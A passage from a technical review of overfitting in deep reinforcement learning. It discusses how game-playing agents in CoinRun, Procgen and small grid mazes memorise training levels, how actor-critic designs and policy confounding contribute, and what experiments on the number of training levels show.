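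A more serious limit is that the result gives only an upper bound on the gap. A policy that carries little information about its training levels must have a small gap, but one that carries a lot can have a small gap too. It might recognise every training level and still play carefully on all the others. The reviewer who commented on Lemma 3 suggested that a lower bound might also be provable, but the published paper does not include one. A small gap also doesn't mean that a policy is good. An agent that stands still in CoinRun carries no information about its training levels and has no gap, but it never reaches the coin.

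### Earlier work on fixed scenarios

Two decades earlier, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) had used trees of fixed outcomes to find good policies. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, they asked how much simulated experience it takes to choose a policy close to the best in a given class. Their "trajectory trees" are almost the same objects as Bertran and colleagues' instances, although Bertran and colleagues do not cite the paper.

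Kearns and colleagues wanted to reuse the same data to test many policies. In ordinary machine learning, one labelled example can test every candidate rule. A recording of one policy playing a game is less useful, because another policy may soon take a different action, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A trajectory tree stores an outcome for every action at every point. Any policy then traces a path through the tree, and the rewards along that path are its score.

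In their guarantee, Kearns and colleagues are as careful about independence as the reviewer who objected to Lemma 2. For one policy chosen in advance, the scores on different trees are independent, so their average is unlikely to be far from the policy's true value. To cover a class of policies, they add up each policy's chance of having a misleading score. For N policies, the number of trees required grows only with the logarithm of N. If every score is accurate to within ε, the policy with the best score has a true value within 2ε of the best in the class.

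The same reasoning applies to ten pulls of the seven-arm bandit. The following table gives a number of instances large enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every score per pull is within 0.1 of its true value. Fewer instances might also be enough.

| Policies under consideration | Size of the class | Sufficient instances |
|---|---|---|
| One policy chosen in advance | 1 | 185 |
| Every fixed sequence of ten pulls | 7¹⁰, about 282 million | 1,160 |
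| Every policy that also reacts to payoffs | 7¹⁰²³ | 100,000 |

An agent that can react to payoffs can work out which instance it is on, and allowing this raises the requirement almost a hundredfold. For infinite classes, Kearns and colleagues replace the logarithm with the VC dimension. In a game with two actions, this is the size of the largest set of histories for which the class contains a policy matching each possible combination of choices. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost any pattern, including accidental features of particular levels.

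When there are two actions, a trajectory tree doubles in size with each extra step. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) presents a more compact method, which Kearns and colleagues had mentioned as work in preparation. It moves all of a game's randomness to the start. A *scenario* is a starting state and a list of random numbers, and each step uses the next number on the list. Once the list is fixed, the same actions always have the same results, as in a game built from a seed. A short list therefore replaces a whole tree, although different branches share the same random numbers.

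PEGASUS scores every policy on the same scenarios and searches for the one with the highest average. This is very close to training on a fixed set of levels, and it can work well when the policies are simple. Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal a kilometre away. The policy set the handlebars and the rider's lean from 15 hand-picked features, with 30 adjustable weights. Ng and Jordan repeated the search ten times and tested each policy on 50 new rides. The longest ride was about 1.07 km, compared with about 7 km for policies from an earlier method.

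Ng and Jordan also proved that a policy class can look simple and still overfit. In their counterexample, each policy always presses the same one of infinitely many buttons, and each press wins or loses a point with equal probability. Each button wins on a different half of the possible random numbers, and however many scenarios the designer draws, some button wins on all of them. That button scores 1 on the drawn scenarios, but its true value is 0. Their remedy is to limit the combined complexity of the policies and the way the simulator uses its random numbers.

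Bertran and colleagues' agents have far more than 30 weights. Their image-processing network and 256-unit LSTM give them much more capacity to store details of their levels, so guarantees based on a restricted class of policies are of little help. *DESPOT* (2016), a later method that plans on sampled scenarios, uses a penalty instead of a fixed restriction. According to *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the basic version tended to choose policies that did well on the sampled scenarios but poorly in general. The improved version weighs a policy's score on the scenarios against its size, so it chooses a larger policy only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Its theoretical guarantee requires that some small policy is close to the best.

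## How an agent recognises the level it is on

An agent can use a memorised route only if it can work out which level it is on. According to Bertran and colleagues, an agent in CoinRun can get this information from how a level looks and what happens in it.

### Appearance

CoinRun levels have different background themes, which do not affect where the obstacles are. In a fixed set of levels, however, a particular background may always appear with a clear landing spot, so the agent can learn to jump when it sees that background.

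In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues use the title term for an agent's reliance on parts of the image that are irrelevant to how the game works. Their main example is Sonic the Hedgehog, with 47 training levels and a reward for moving forward. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, clouds and background textures. Clouds slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so they indicate how far he has come.

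Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and it still reached the target training reward of 5,000. A training level always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so the agent can learn what to press at each moment without seeing the level. The timer alone isn't enough to tell the 47 levels apart, because it starts at the same reading on all of them. The score and ring count may help, because they differ between levels as play goes on.

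Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training improved the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Relying on the scoreboard therefore made the agents somewhat worse on new levels, but most of their difficulty with those levels remained after it was covered.

To study this effect separately, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the observations differ between levels. The agent sees

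h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state, f encodes it the same way on every level, g_θ encodes it in a way that depends on the level θ, and h combines the two. In the simplest version, with one training level, a linear policy can take any share of its information from f and the rest from g_θ. Every mixture earns the same training reward, but only the policy that ignores g_θ works on new levels. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the policy's reliance on g_θ.

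They also tested pure memorisation by showing agents only the g_θ half. In one test, a standard image network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while a network with more parameters could not memorise even two. A larger network is therefore not always better at memorising levels. On CoinRun, however, all sixteen networks they trained on 100 levels scored at least 9 out of 10 in training, and none scored above 6.5 on new levels. Appearance is only one possible cause of that gap, because CoinRun levels also differ in layout.

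### Events

If every level had the same background, an agent could still identify levels from what happens in them. Bertran and colleagues give the example of a training set in which only one level has two enemies before the first platform. An agent that has passed two enemies and then reaches a platform must be on that level, so it can play the rest from memory.

An agent needs few such clues to identify a level. If each yes-or-no fact about the opening rules out half of the remaining levels, nine facts can identify one level among 500. Real clues are less efficient, but the agent only needs to narrow the set to levels on which the same risky move is safe.

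This source of information is harder to remove than a background. A designer can randomise the scenery without removing anything the agent needs, but the agent can't play properly without seeing the enemies and platforms. Hiding past events from the agent isn't a good solution either, because the memory that helps it identify the level is also needed to keep track of enemies that are off screen.

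If the agent could observe the complete state of the game, a designer could base the policy on that state and discard the history. In CoinRun the agent needs its history, but training for reward does not teach it to keep only the parts that help to estimate the state, because by Lemma 3 a summary of the history that identifies the level can yield more reward on the training set.

### Why estimating value takes more information than acting

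Level-specific information can also enter a network because of how the training algorithm works. Many algorithms train a policy, called the *actor*, together with a *critic* that estimates the value of the agent's current situation. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm of this type, compares what happened after an action with what the critic expected. The difference is an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

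A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the value of following the policy from state s. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that an accurate critic needs to know more about the level than a good actor does. Its example is two levels of Ninja, a platform game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that also includes CoinRun. The two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. The best action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50.

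The goal is worth 10 and the discount factor in these experiments was 0.999, so the opening position has a value of about 9.77 in the short level and 9.52 in the long one. The visible layout does not show how long each level is. A critic that cannot tell the levels apart does best by predicting the average, 9.64, for both, but one that associates the black background with the short level and the blue background with the long one can predict both values exactly. Training minimises the critic's squared error, so it favours learning this association, even though the actor does not need it here.

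A difference of 0.25 is a weak incentive. Survival probably matters more, since a level where the agent usually dies has a much lower value than one it usually finishes. PPO averaged 7.3 out of 10 on the Ninja training levels, so roughly a quarter of its attempts failed.

The actor and critic often share most of a single network. The shared part turns the image into a set of features, and two small output layers turn those features into action probabilities and a value estimate. Sharing saves computation and can produce better features, but the two tasks may require different ones, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Once the critic's training has put level-specific features into the shared part, the actor can use them too. Doing so raises the training reward wherever the same move is safe on one level and fatal on another.

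Raileanu and Fergus give evidence that critics memorise levels. In a Ninja level, the value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly from start to finish, as if the agent had information about how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. In three games, the predictions for the first image of each level also varied less as the number of training levels increased.

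In most games, agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels. This correlation does not show that an accurate critic causes poor generalisation. Adding levels could explain both trends, because it makes values harder to memorise and gives the actor more varied practice. Separating the actor from the critic is a better test of whether an accurate critic harms generalisation.

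### The Raileanu and Fergus method

Using two entirely separate networks had worked badly in earlier experiments. The feedback from policy training is sparse and noisy, and an actor without the critic's help struggled to learn useful features from images. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the actor a different prediction task. In their method, DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), one network learns the value, while the other learns the policy and also predicts the advantage of each action. The policy network maximises

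J_π + α_s S_π − α_a L_A

J_π is PPO's usual policy objective, S_π rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, and L_A is the squared error of the advantage predictions. The two α terms are weights. The value network's error does not affect the policy network's features.

The Ninja levels show why predicting advantages might help. Wasting one step at the start delays reaching the goal by one step, which lowers the value by 0.1%. The advantage of wasting a step is therefore about −0.0098 on the short level and −0.0095 on the long one. The difference between these advantages is about a thousandth of the difference between the two values, so there is far less to gain from telling the levels apart.

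Accurately predicting the advantage of the running jump, however, requires knowing the level. In the two-route example, for an agent that normally takes the safe route, the advantage of jumping is +1.22 on a clear level and −5.47 on a hazardous one. DAAC removes the actor's need to encode a level's length for value prediction, but the actor can still get more reward in training by learning which landing spots are clear.

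A second method, IDAAC (Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), adds a discriminator, a network that receives the policy network's features for two moments in the same attempt and predicts which came first. The policy network is trained to make this impossible. If it succeeds, its features contain no usable information about how much of the level remains. They may still identify the level, because a background theme that stays the same throughout an attempt, for example, doesn't help the discriminator order two moments. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge the focus on remaining steps as a limitation.

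The agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. They had no LSTM and saw one image at a time, so they could identify a level only from what was on the screen. On a scale where PPO's score is 100, IDAAC scored 163.7 on new levels and DAAC scored 162.3. The best competing method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), scored 152.2. PPG trains the policy and the value in alternating phases but still uses value predictions to shape the policy network's features.

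The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6, so most of the improvement came from DAAC. Large gains in a few games also raise the overall average, while in the median game IDAAC scored about 36% higher than PPO on new levels.

The following table gives average rewards on training levels and new levels for five of the games.

| Game | PPO: training / new | PPG: training / new | IDAAC: training / new |
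|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.4 / 8.6 | 9.9 / 8.9 | 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| Ninja | 7.3 / 5.9 | 8.9 / 6.6 | 8.9 / 6.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 9.0 / 5.1 | 6.4 / 5.6 |

The Climber results support the argument best. PPG and IDAAC did equally well on the training levels, but PPG lost most of its score on new ones. The results are less supportive in Ninja, the game Raileanu and Fergus use to explain the problem. IDAAC scored higher than PPO on new Ninja levels, but its generalisation gap was wider, at 2.1 points compared with 1.4. In Maze, IDAAC narrowed the gap mainly because it scored lower on the training levels.

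Raileanu and Fergus report overall scores on the training levels of 144.5 for PPG and 132.2 for their own method, IDAAC, although they write that their methods outperformed every alternative there too.

Raileanu and Fergus tested two partial versions of DAAC to find out which parts mattered. One used a separate value network but still had the policy network predict values. The other added advantage prediction to PPO's shared network. DAAC did better than both in most games, which suggests that keeping value prediction out of the policy network and predicting advantages both help. They say they have no firm theoretical explanation for the benefit of advantages.

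Raileanu and Fergus also changed the backgrounds of 1,000 images from training levels and measured how the networks responded. The features and predictions of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between the methods. Raileanu and Fergus consider the action-probability measurement inconclusive because some of Procgen's actions have identical effects, so two policies can choose different actions and still behave alike. Their results therefore show that separation improved scores and made features less sensitive to backgrounds, but they do not directly show that the actor stopped using backgrounds to choose its actions.

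*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the features contain about which training level the agent is on. With PPO on Procgen, giving the actor and critic separate networks reduced this information by 20% in the actor and increased it by 35% in the critic, compared with a shared network. This supports the claim that a shared network picks up level-specific information because of the critic. Garcin and colleagues also proved a bound on the generalisation gap, with the same form as Lemma 4, in terms of the level information in the actor's features.

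Even an ideal actor can rarely avoid keeping some information about which level it is on. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An overfitted agent might learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that on level 1 it should reject the triangle. An ideal actor keeps only the correct verdict on the current part. But some levels have more defective parts than others, so even a feature that means only "reject" gives a slight hint about the level.

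How much the critic memorises also depends on how it is trained. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), delaying the critic's updates made it less prone to memorise training levels on Procgen.

### Policy confounding

An agent can also develop brittle habits in an environment that has only one layout. Once it settles on a route, it can use its position on that route in place of facts it would otherwise have to remember. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading correlation between its position and those facts.

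The paper's main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel right and choose between a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of 1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes past observations, so it can remember the colour.

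Early in training, the agent wanders between the upper and lower rows and needs the remembered signal to choose a goal. Later it settles on two shortest routes, an upper one after a green signal and a lower one after a purple signal. Being in the upper row then means the signal was green, so the network can ignore the remembered signal after the first move without losing any reward. This works only if the agent chooses routes that don't overlap, and the maze also has equally short routes that do overlap.

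Suau and colleagues tested the agents in a version with ice in the middle, which makes agents slide from the upper row to the lower row and vice versa. An agent that still uses the signal can cross back and reach the correct goal, but one that relies on its row will continue to the wrong goal and receive −1 instead of 1.

Averaged over ten runs, PPO's return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their preferred routes, while their return in the original maze stayed high. The observations do not show the ice, so the agents were not reacting to an unfamiliar sight. Every position they slid into was also reachable during training.

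Suau and colleagues checked the explanation by swapping the colour of the signal in the agent's remembered observations and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the starting position.

DQN, which also learns from stored experience collected under earlier policies, did well in both mazes when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only the latest 10,000, its performance in the icy maze declined too. Older experience includes attempts in which the agent's row and the signal did not match, so the signal remains useful for predicting reward. Randomly overriding some of the agent's actions had a similar benefit in the icy maze.

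The formal definition compares observing a situation with creating it. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's network uses. The policy π confounds this summary if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives in the situation by following its policy. On the right, "do" means placing the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always gets 1. An agent placed there gets 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

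A confounded agent stops using information that it still needs, whereas a speedrun-like agent, which has memorised its training levels, uses information that it would not have on a new level. The two problems can occur together, since an agent that repeats one memorised route on each training level sees little outside that route.

The Sonic timer has features of both. Suau and colleagues give a similar example, a grid with a fixed start and a visible clock. Once the agent always takes the same path, it can tell its location from the time and choose every action using only the clock. If something delays it by one step, the clock and its location no longer match.

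### The advantage function and broken habits

A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), examined whether weighting policy updates by advantages instead of Q-values makes these habits less likely. Raileanu and Fergus had used the advantage differently, training the policy network to predict it.

The worked example is Key2Door, a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. In training, the agent starts near the key, so it almost always has the key by the time it reaches the last cell. In the test, it starts in that cell without the key and has to go back for it.

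Suppose the network ignores whether the agent has the key and uses only its location. The Q-value of moving right from the last cell is 1 with the key and 0 without it, however good the policy is. The advantages change as the policy improves:

| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key in the last cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
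|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful visit to the door makes the agent more likely to move right, and a visit without the key has no effect because its weight is 0. With advantages, the common successes soon have almost no effect, while a rare failure strongly reduces the probability of moving right without the key. Training then favours keeping track of the key.

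Suau proves that this scaling is general:

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is how often this state-action pair occurs among all the pairs that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. In the first row of the table, P for moving right with the key is 0.832 × 0.5, or 0.416, and Q̃ is about 0.477. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477), or 0.305.

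Subtracting the value does not change the average policy update over unlimited data. It helps in practice because batches are limited and may contain no attempts without the key. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and a third small environment, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, in all three environments. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the altered ones. Another signal swap in the Frozen T-Maze showed that, after 100,000 steps, agents trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal beyond the starting cell, while agents trained on advantages used it throughout the maze. The agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, which may itself have kept the signal useful.

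PPO failed in the original Frozen T-Maze experiment even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this failure to a common implementation step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so they no longer shrink as successes become routine. In the follow-up experiments, agents trained with this rescaling did badly in the altered environments. All three environments were small grids built to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about whether advantages prevent it in more complex games.

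## What experiments show about speed, success and the number of levels

Bertran and colleagues tested for speedrunning by comparing CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels with an agent that got a new level on every attempt. If agents memorise fast routes, those trained on 500 levels should reach the coin sooner on those levels and fail more often on new ones. The agent with the least protection against overfitting showed both effects, but it was barely faster on new levels.

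### Return and speed in CoinRun

All five agents had an LSTM and trained for 256 million steps. The first, the baseline, used batch normalisation, a standard method that rescales the signals inside a network, and had no other protection against overfitting. The second added a weight penalty, which keeps the numbers in the network small. The third added both the penalty and Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the image during training. The fourth used Bertran and colleagues' own method, an ensemble of ten policies, each trained on part of the training set. The fifth trained on unlimited levels.

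| Agent | Return, training levels | Return, new levels | Extra steps to coin, training levels | Extra steps to coin, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | – | – |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 1.34 ± 7.94 | 1.73 ± 12.71 |
| Penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 3.30 ± 8.79 | 0.45 ± 11.54 |
| Ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 | 2.73 ± 8.15 | 1.14 ± 12.28 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 4.65 ± 8.39 | 1.51 ± 12.49 |

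The coin is worth 10, so the average scores imply that the baseline agent collected it in about 97% of attempts on training levels and 75% on new ones. The agent trained on unlimited levels collected it in about 91% of attempts on both. Its "training levels" score comes from the 500 levels the other agents trained on, so both of its scores measure play on unfamiliar levels.

The last two columns compare the agents' speed. For each level that both agents finish, Bertran and colleagues subtract the baseline agent's time to the coin from the other agent's. A positive number means the other agent was slower, which they interpret as greater caution. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of this difference.

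On the training levels, all four agents were slower than the baseline. The unlimited-level agent was the slowest, taking an average of 4.65 more steps than the baseline in attempts that last roughly 45 to 50. The difference varied greatly from level to level (standard deviation 8.39), so the unlimited-level agent was probably faster than the baseline on many levels. The average is still fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.4 steps, because both agents finish about 450 of the 500 levels. This estimate leaves out differences between training runs, which could be larger.

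Knowing its training levels helped the baseline agent finish more of them and finish them sooner, and finishing more levels contributed slightly more to its advantage. The unlimited-level agent collected the coin about 6% less often on these levels. It also arrived 4.65 steps later, which reduces the coin's value by about 4.6% with a discount factor of 0.99.

### Problems with the speed evidence

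The baseline agent had no weight penalty, while the other four agents all had the same one, so the number of levels was not the only difference between the baseline and the unlimited-level agent. A fairer comparison is between the unlimited-level agent and the agent with only the weight penalty, which trained on 500 levels. The difference in speed is then about 3.3 steps, though this is approximate because the two averages cover slightly different levels. Most of the slowdown remains, but the penalty may account for more than a quarter of it.

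Some of the unlimited-level agent's slowness may also come from incomplete training rather than caution. Bertran and colleagues treat this agent as the standard for good generalisation, yet it missed the coin on about one new level in ten. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on unlimited levels for the same number of steps, and their better network scored about 98 out of 100. The two results are not directly comparable, because Cobbe and colleagues' agents had no LSTM, saw their velocity displayed on the screen and used a discount factor of 0.999.

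Slower agents did not consistently generalise better. Among the three agents with extra protection against overfitting, the Cutout agent was the slowest on the training levels, but the ensemble scored higher on new ones. Both differences are small. The weight penalty alone made the agent 1.34 steps slower and raised its return on new levels by only 0.02.

On new levels, the unlimited-level agent was only 1.51 steps slower than the baseline, with a standard error of about 0.7. One reason for caution is that the speed measure counts only successes. If the baseline agent takes a running jump and lands on an obstacle, it never reaches the coin, so that level is left out of the comparison. The baseline agent failed on a quarter of new levels, and Bertran and colleagues do not break these failures down by cause, so it is unclear how many came from fatal shortcuts.

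Excluding failures probably does not explain why the baseline agent in CoinRun lost most of its speed advantage on new levels. In the two-route example, the memorising agent is on average 16 steps faster than the cautious one on training levels. If it treats each new level like a random training level, it is still about 15 steps faster on the new levels it survives. The CoinRun agent may have hesitated or got stuck where it did not recognise the layout, offsetting the time it saved elsewhere. That would fit an agent that is fast because it knows its levels, but not one that rushes through new levels as it does through training levels.

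Bertran and colleagues also measured how often each agent used each of the seven actions over a whole attempt, and compared these frequencies with those of the unlimited-level agent. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical, was 0.57 for the baseline agent on both training levels and new levels. With the weight penalty, it fell to about 0.2 on both, even though the return on new levels barely changed. The unlimited-level agent had the same penalty, so the drop may partly reflect the shared penalty rather than good generalisation. Averaging over an attempt also discards where each jump happened, so an agent could jump as often as the unlimited-level agent but in the wrong places.

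All of this evidence comes from one game. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bertran and colleagues wrote that results from even one more Procgen game would have strengthened the paper significantly. The reviewer also wanted the new speed and similarity measures applied to more of the existing methods for reducing overfitting.

The experiment does not separate memorised shortcuts from poor visual generalisation, which is its most important gap. The baseline agent may have failed on new levels because it jumped regardless of what was ahead, or because it did not recognise an obstacle against an unfamiliar background. A direct test would put an obstacle where the agent usually lands in a training level, out of view until after it jumps. If the agent still jumped, poor vision could not be the reason. The experimenter would also need to run the unlimited-level agent on the same edited levels,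 because a running jump might be a reasonable gamble there. Researchers have edited CoinRun levels in a similar way, by moving the coin, to study goal misgeneralisation.

### Memorised layouts without visual clues

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating layout from appearance in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. They hid the walls and the goal in Maze, a Procgen game in which the agent has to find a goal. The agent could detect a wall only by trying to move and failing. Every maze therefore looked the same at first, so unfamiliar scenery could not confuse the agent on a new one.

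An agent with memory, trained on 128 of these mazes, reached the goal in 85% of attempts on them, but on new mazes it did about as well as an agent that moves at random. Level identification from events would produce this result. The agent would bump into a few walls, which narrow down the maze it could be in, and then follow a memorised route. A level-general policy was also possible, because an agent can search an unknown maze systematically, for example by following one wall.

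The experiment shows that an agent can memorise layouts without help from backgrounds. Nothing in the maze can kill the agent, so the experiment does not test whether it takes dangerous shortcuts.

Another comparison by Zisselman and colleagues used the normal, visible versions of three Procgen games. They trained some agents for the usual reward and others to explore. The exploring agents earned reward for reaching situations that looked different from those earlier in the attempt. After training on 200 levels, the gaps between training and new levels were:

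| Game | Agents trained for the game's reward | Agents trained to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

In Maze, the exploring agent visited every place it could reach but avoided the goal, because touching it would end the attempt. To do this in new mazes, it must have recognised walls and goals, so training on 200 levels can teach an agent to recognise them fairly well. This makes poor vision a less convincing explanation for the 38.8% gap. It is still a possible one, because an agent can explore by looking at the nearest walls but must interpret the whole picture to take a direct route to the goal.

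Only the exploring agents had memory, but this difference does not seem to explain the result, because Zisselman and colleagues found that adding memory to the reward-seeking agents made them perform worse. The drop in performance fits the idea that memory helps an agent identify its training levels.

### How many levels agents needed in experiments from 2018 to 2020

Researchers have much more evidence about the number of training levels than about speed. Most of it is several years old, but the main pattern appeared in every study.

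Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10 to 10,000 small mazes. The agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones, and the highest possible return was 2.1. In a second version, the researchers used a coin flip to make each object in a training maze good or bad, and kept that choice whenever the agent returned to the maze. Mazes the agents had not trained on kept the normal rewards.

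| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training / new | Random rewards: training / new |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent scored perfectly on its training mazes, so training scores could not be used to predict performance on new mazes. The agent trained on 10 mazes got a negative score on new ones, while the agent trained on 10,000 still scored perfectly.

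The random rewards resemble the hidden hazard in the two-route example. The agent can no longer tell from an object's appearance whether to approach it, so it has to recognise the maze. Agents did this almost perfectly for up to 1,000 mazes. At 10,000 they still remembered a good deal but fell well short of the maximum. An agent can store a large amount of level-specific information when reward depends on it. The results with normal rewards show that the same kind of network may generalise well when a simple rule works on every level.

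Zhang and colleagues also tested whether random disturbances would expose the memorising agents. On training mazes, the agents still scored highly when they started in random places or when the game repeated their previous action a quarter of the time. They had evidently learned what to do in many positions in each maze, because a memorised sequence of button presses would have failed after the first disturbance. A speedrun-like agent might likewise recover from a slip on a training level and still fail on a new one.

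For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on unlimited levels, repeating each experiment five times. They compared a simple three-layer image network with a deeper one. Scores are out of 100.

| Training levels | Simple network: training / new | Deeper network: training / new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
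| 2,000 | 92.7 / 75.6 | 97.8 / 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 98.1 / 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

The gap shrinks steadily as levels are added, but its size depends heavily on the network. With 4,000 levels, it is nearly 12 points for the simple network and less than 2 for the deeper one. Both networks were trained on the same game with the same incentive to memorise, so the difference must come from what each learns easily. Better vision is a plausible reason for the deeper network's lead. Such a curve therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from memorised routes. Adding levels makes routes harder to memorise, but it also shows the agent more backgrounds and arrangements of obstacles.

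Cobbe and colleagues also tested two games in which agents need memory to play well. In one of them, RandomMazes, the agent sees only a nine-by-nine patch of the maze around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99.2 on those mazes and 87.5 on new ones, and closing the gap took between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes. The game is visually simple, so the unusually large gap probably has more to do with memory and the hidden layout than with vision. The comparison with CoinRun is only suggestive, because the games differ in many other ways.

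In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent searches a larger level for several coins while avoiding monsters. Training scores there fell and then rose again as the number of levels grew:

| Training levels | Training score | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An agent can do well on 100 levels by memorising them. With 1,600 levels, memorising works less well, and the agent has not yet learned to play very well in general. As the set grows further, the agent's score improves even on the levels it trains on. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels. A larger set gives the agent more chances to learn a skill on one level that helps on another.

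In 2020, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended these tests to all 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised training scores, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

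In an experiment from the same paper, agents always played the levels in the same order. Each attempt began on the first level, moved to the next after a success and ended after a failure. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got beyond the twentieth. Tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Many older video-game benchmarks have a similar fixed order, so a high score on them may reflect the same narrow learning.

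### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents, the largest recent collection, on 20 levels each and tested every agent on 500 new levels. They wanted to predict an agent's return on new levels from its network's weights. Predictions based on simple statistics, such as the variance of the weights in each layer, had a correlation of 0.568 with the actual returns, which accounts for about a third of the variation in returns between agents.

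This study provides little evidence about speedrunning. Every agent had the same number of training levels, so the results cannot show how that number affects the gap. Training lasted only 150,000 steps, or about 75 attempts per level if an attempt takes 100 steps, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' agents played each of their 500 levels about 5,000 times. Moulin and colleagues also predicted the return on new levels rather than the gap, so their method may just detect which agents learned to play better overall.

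A small gap can also mislead when an agent plays badly on all levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents with a player that presses buttons at random. After 8 million steps of training on 200 CoinRun levels, the agents had no measurable gap (0.02 points out of 10), because they had learned too little to gain much from memorising. Their return on new levels was 5.72, compared with 3.28 for random play, and they missed the coin on more than four new levels in ten.

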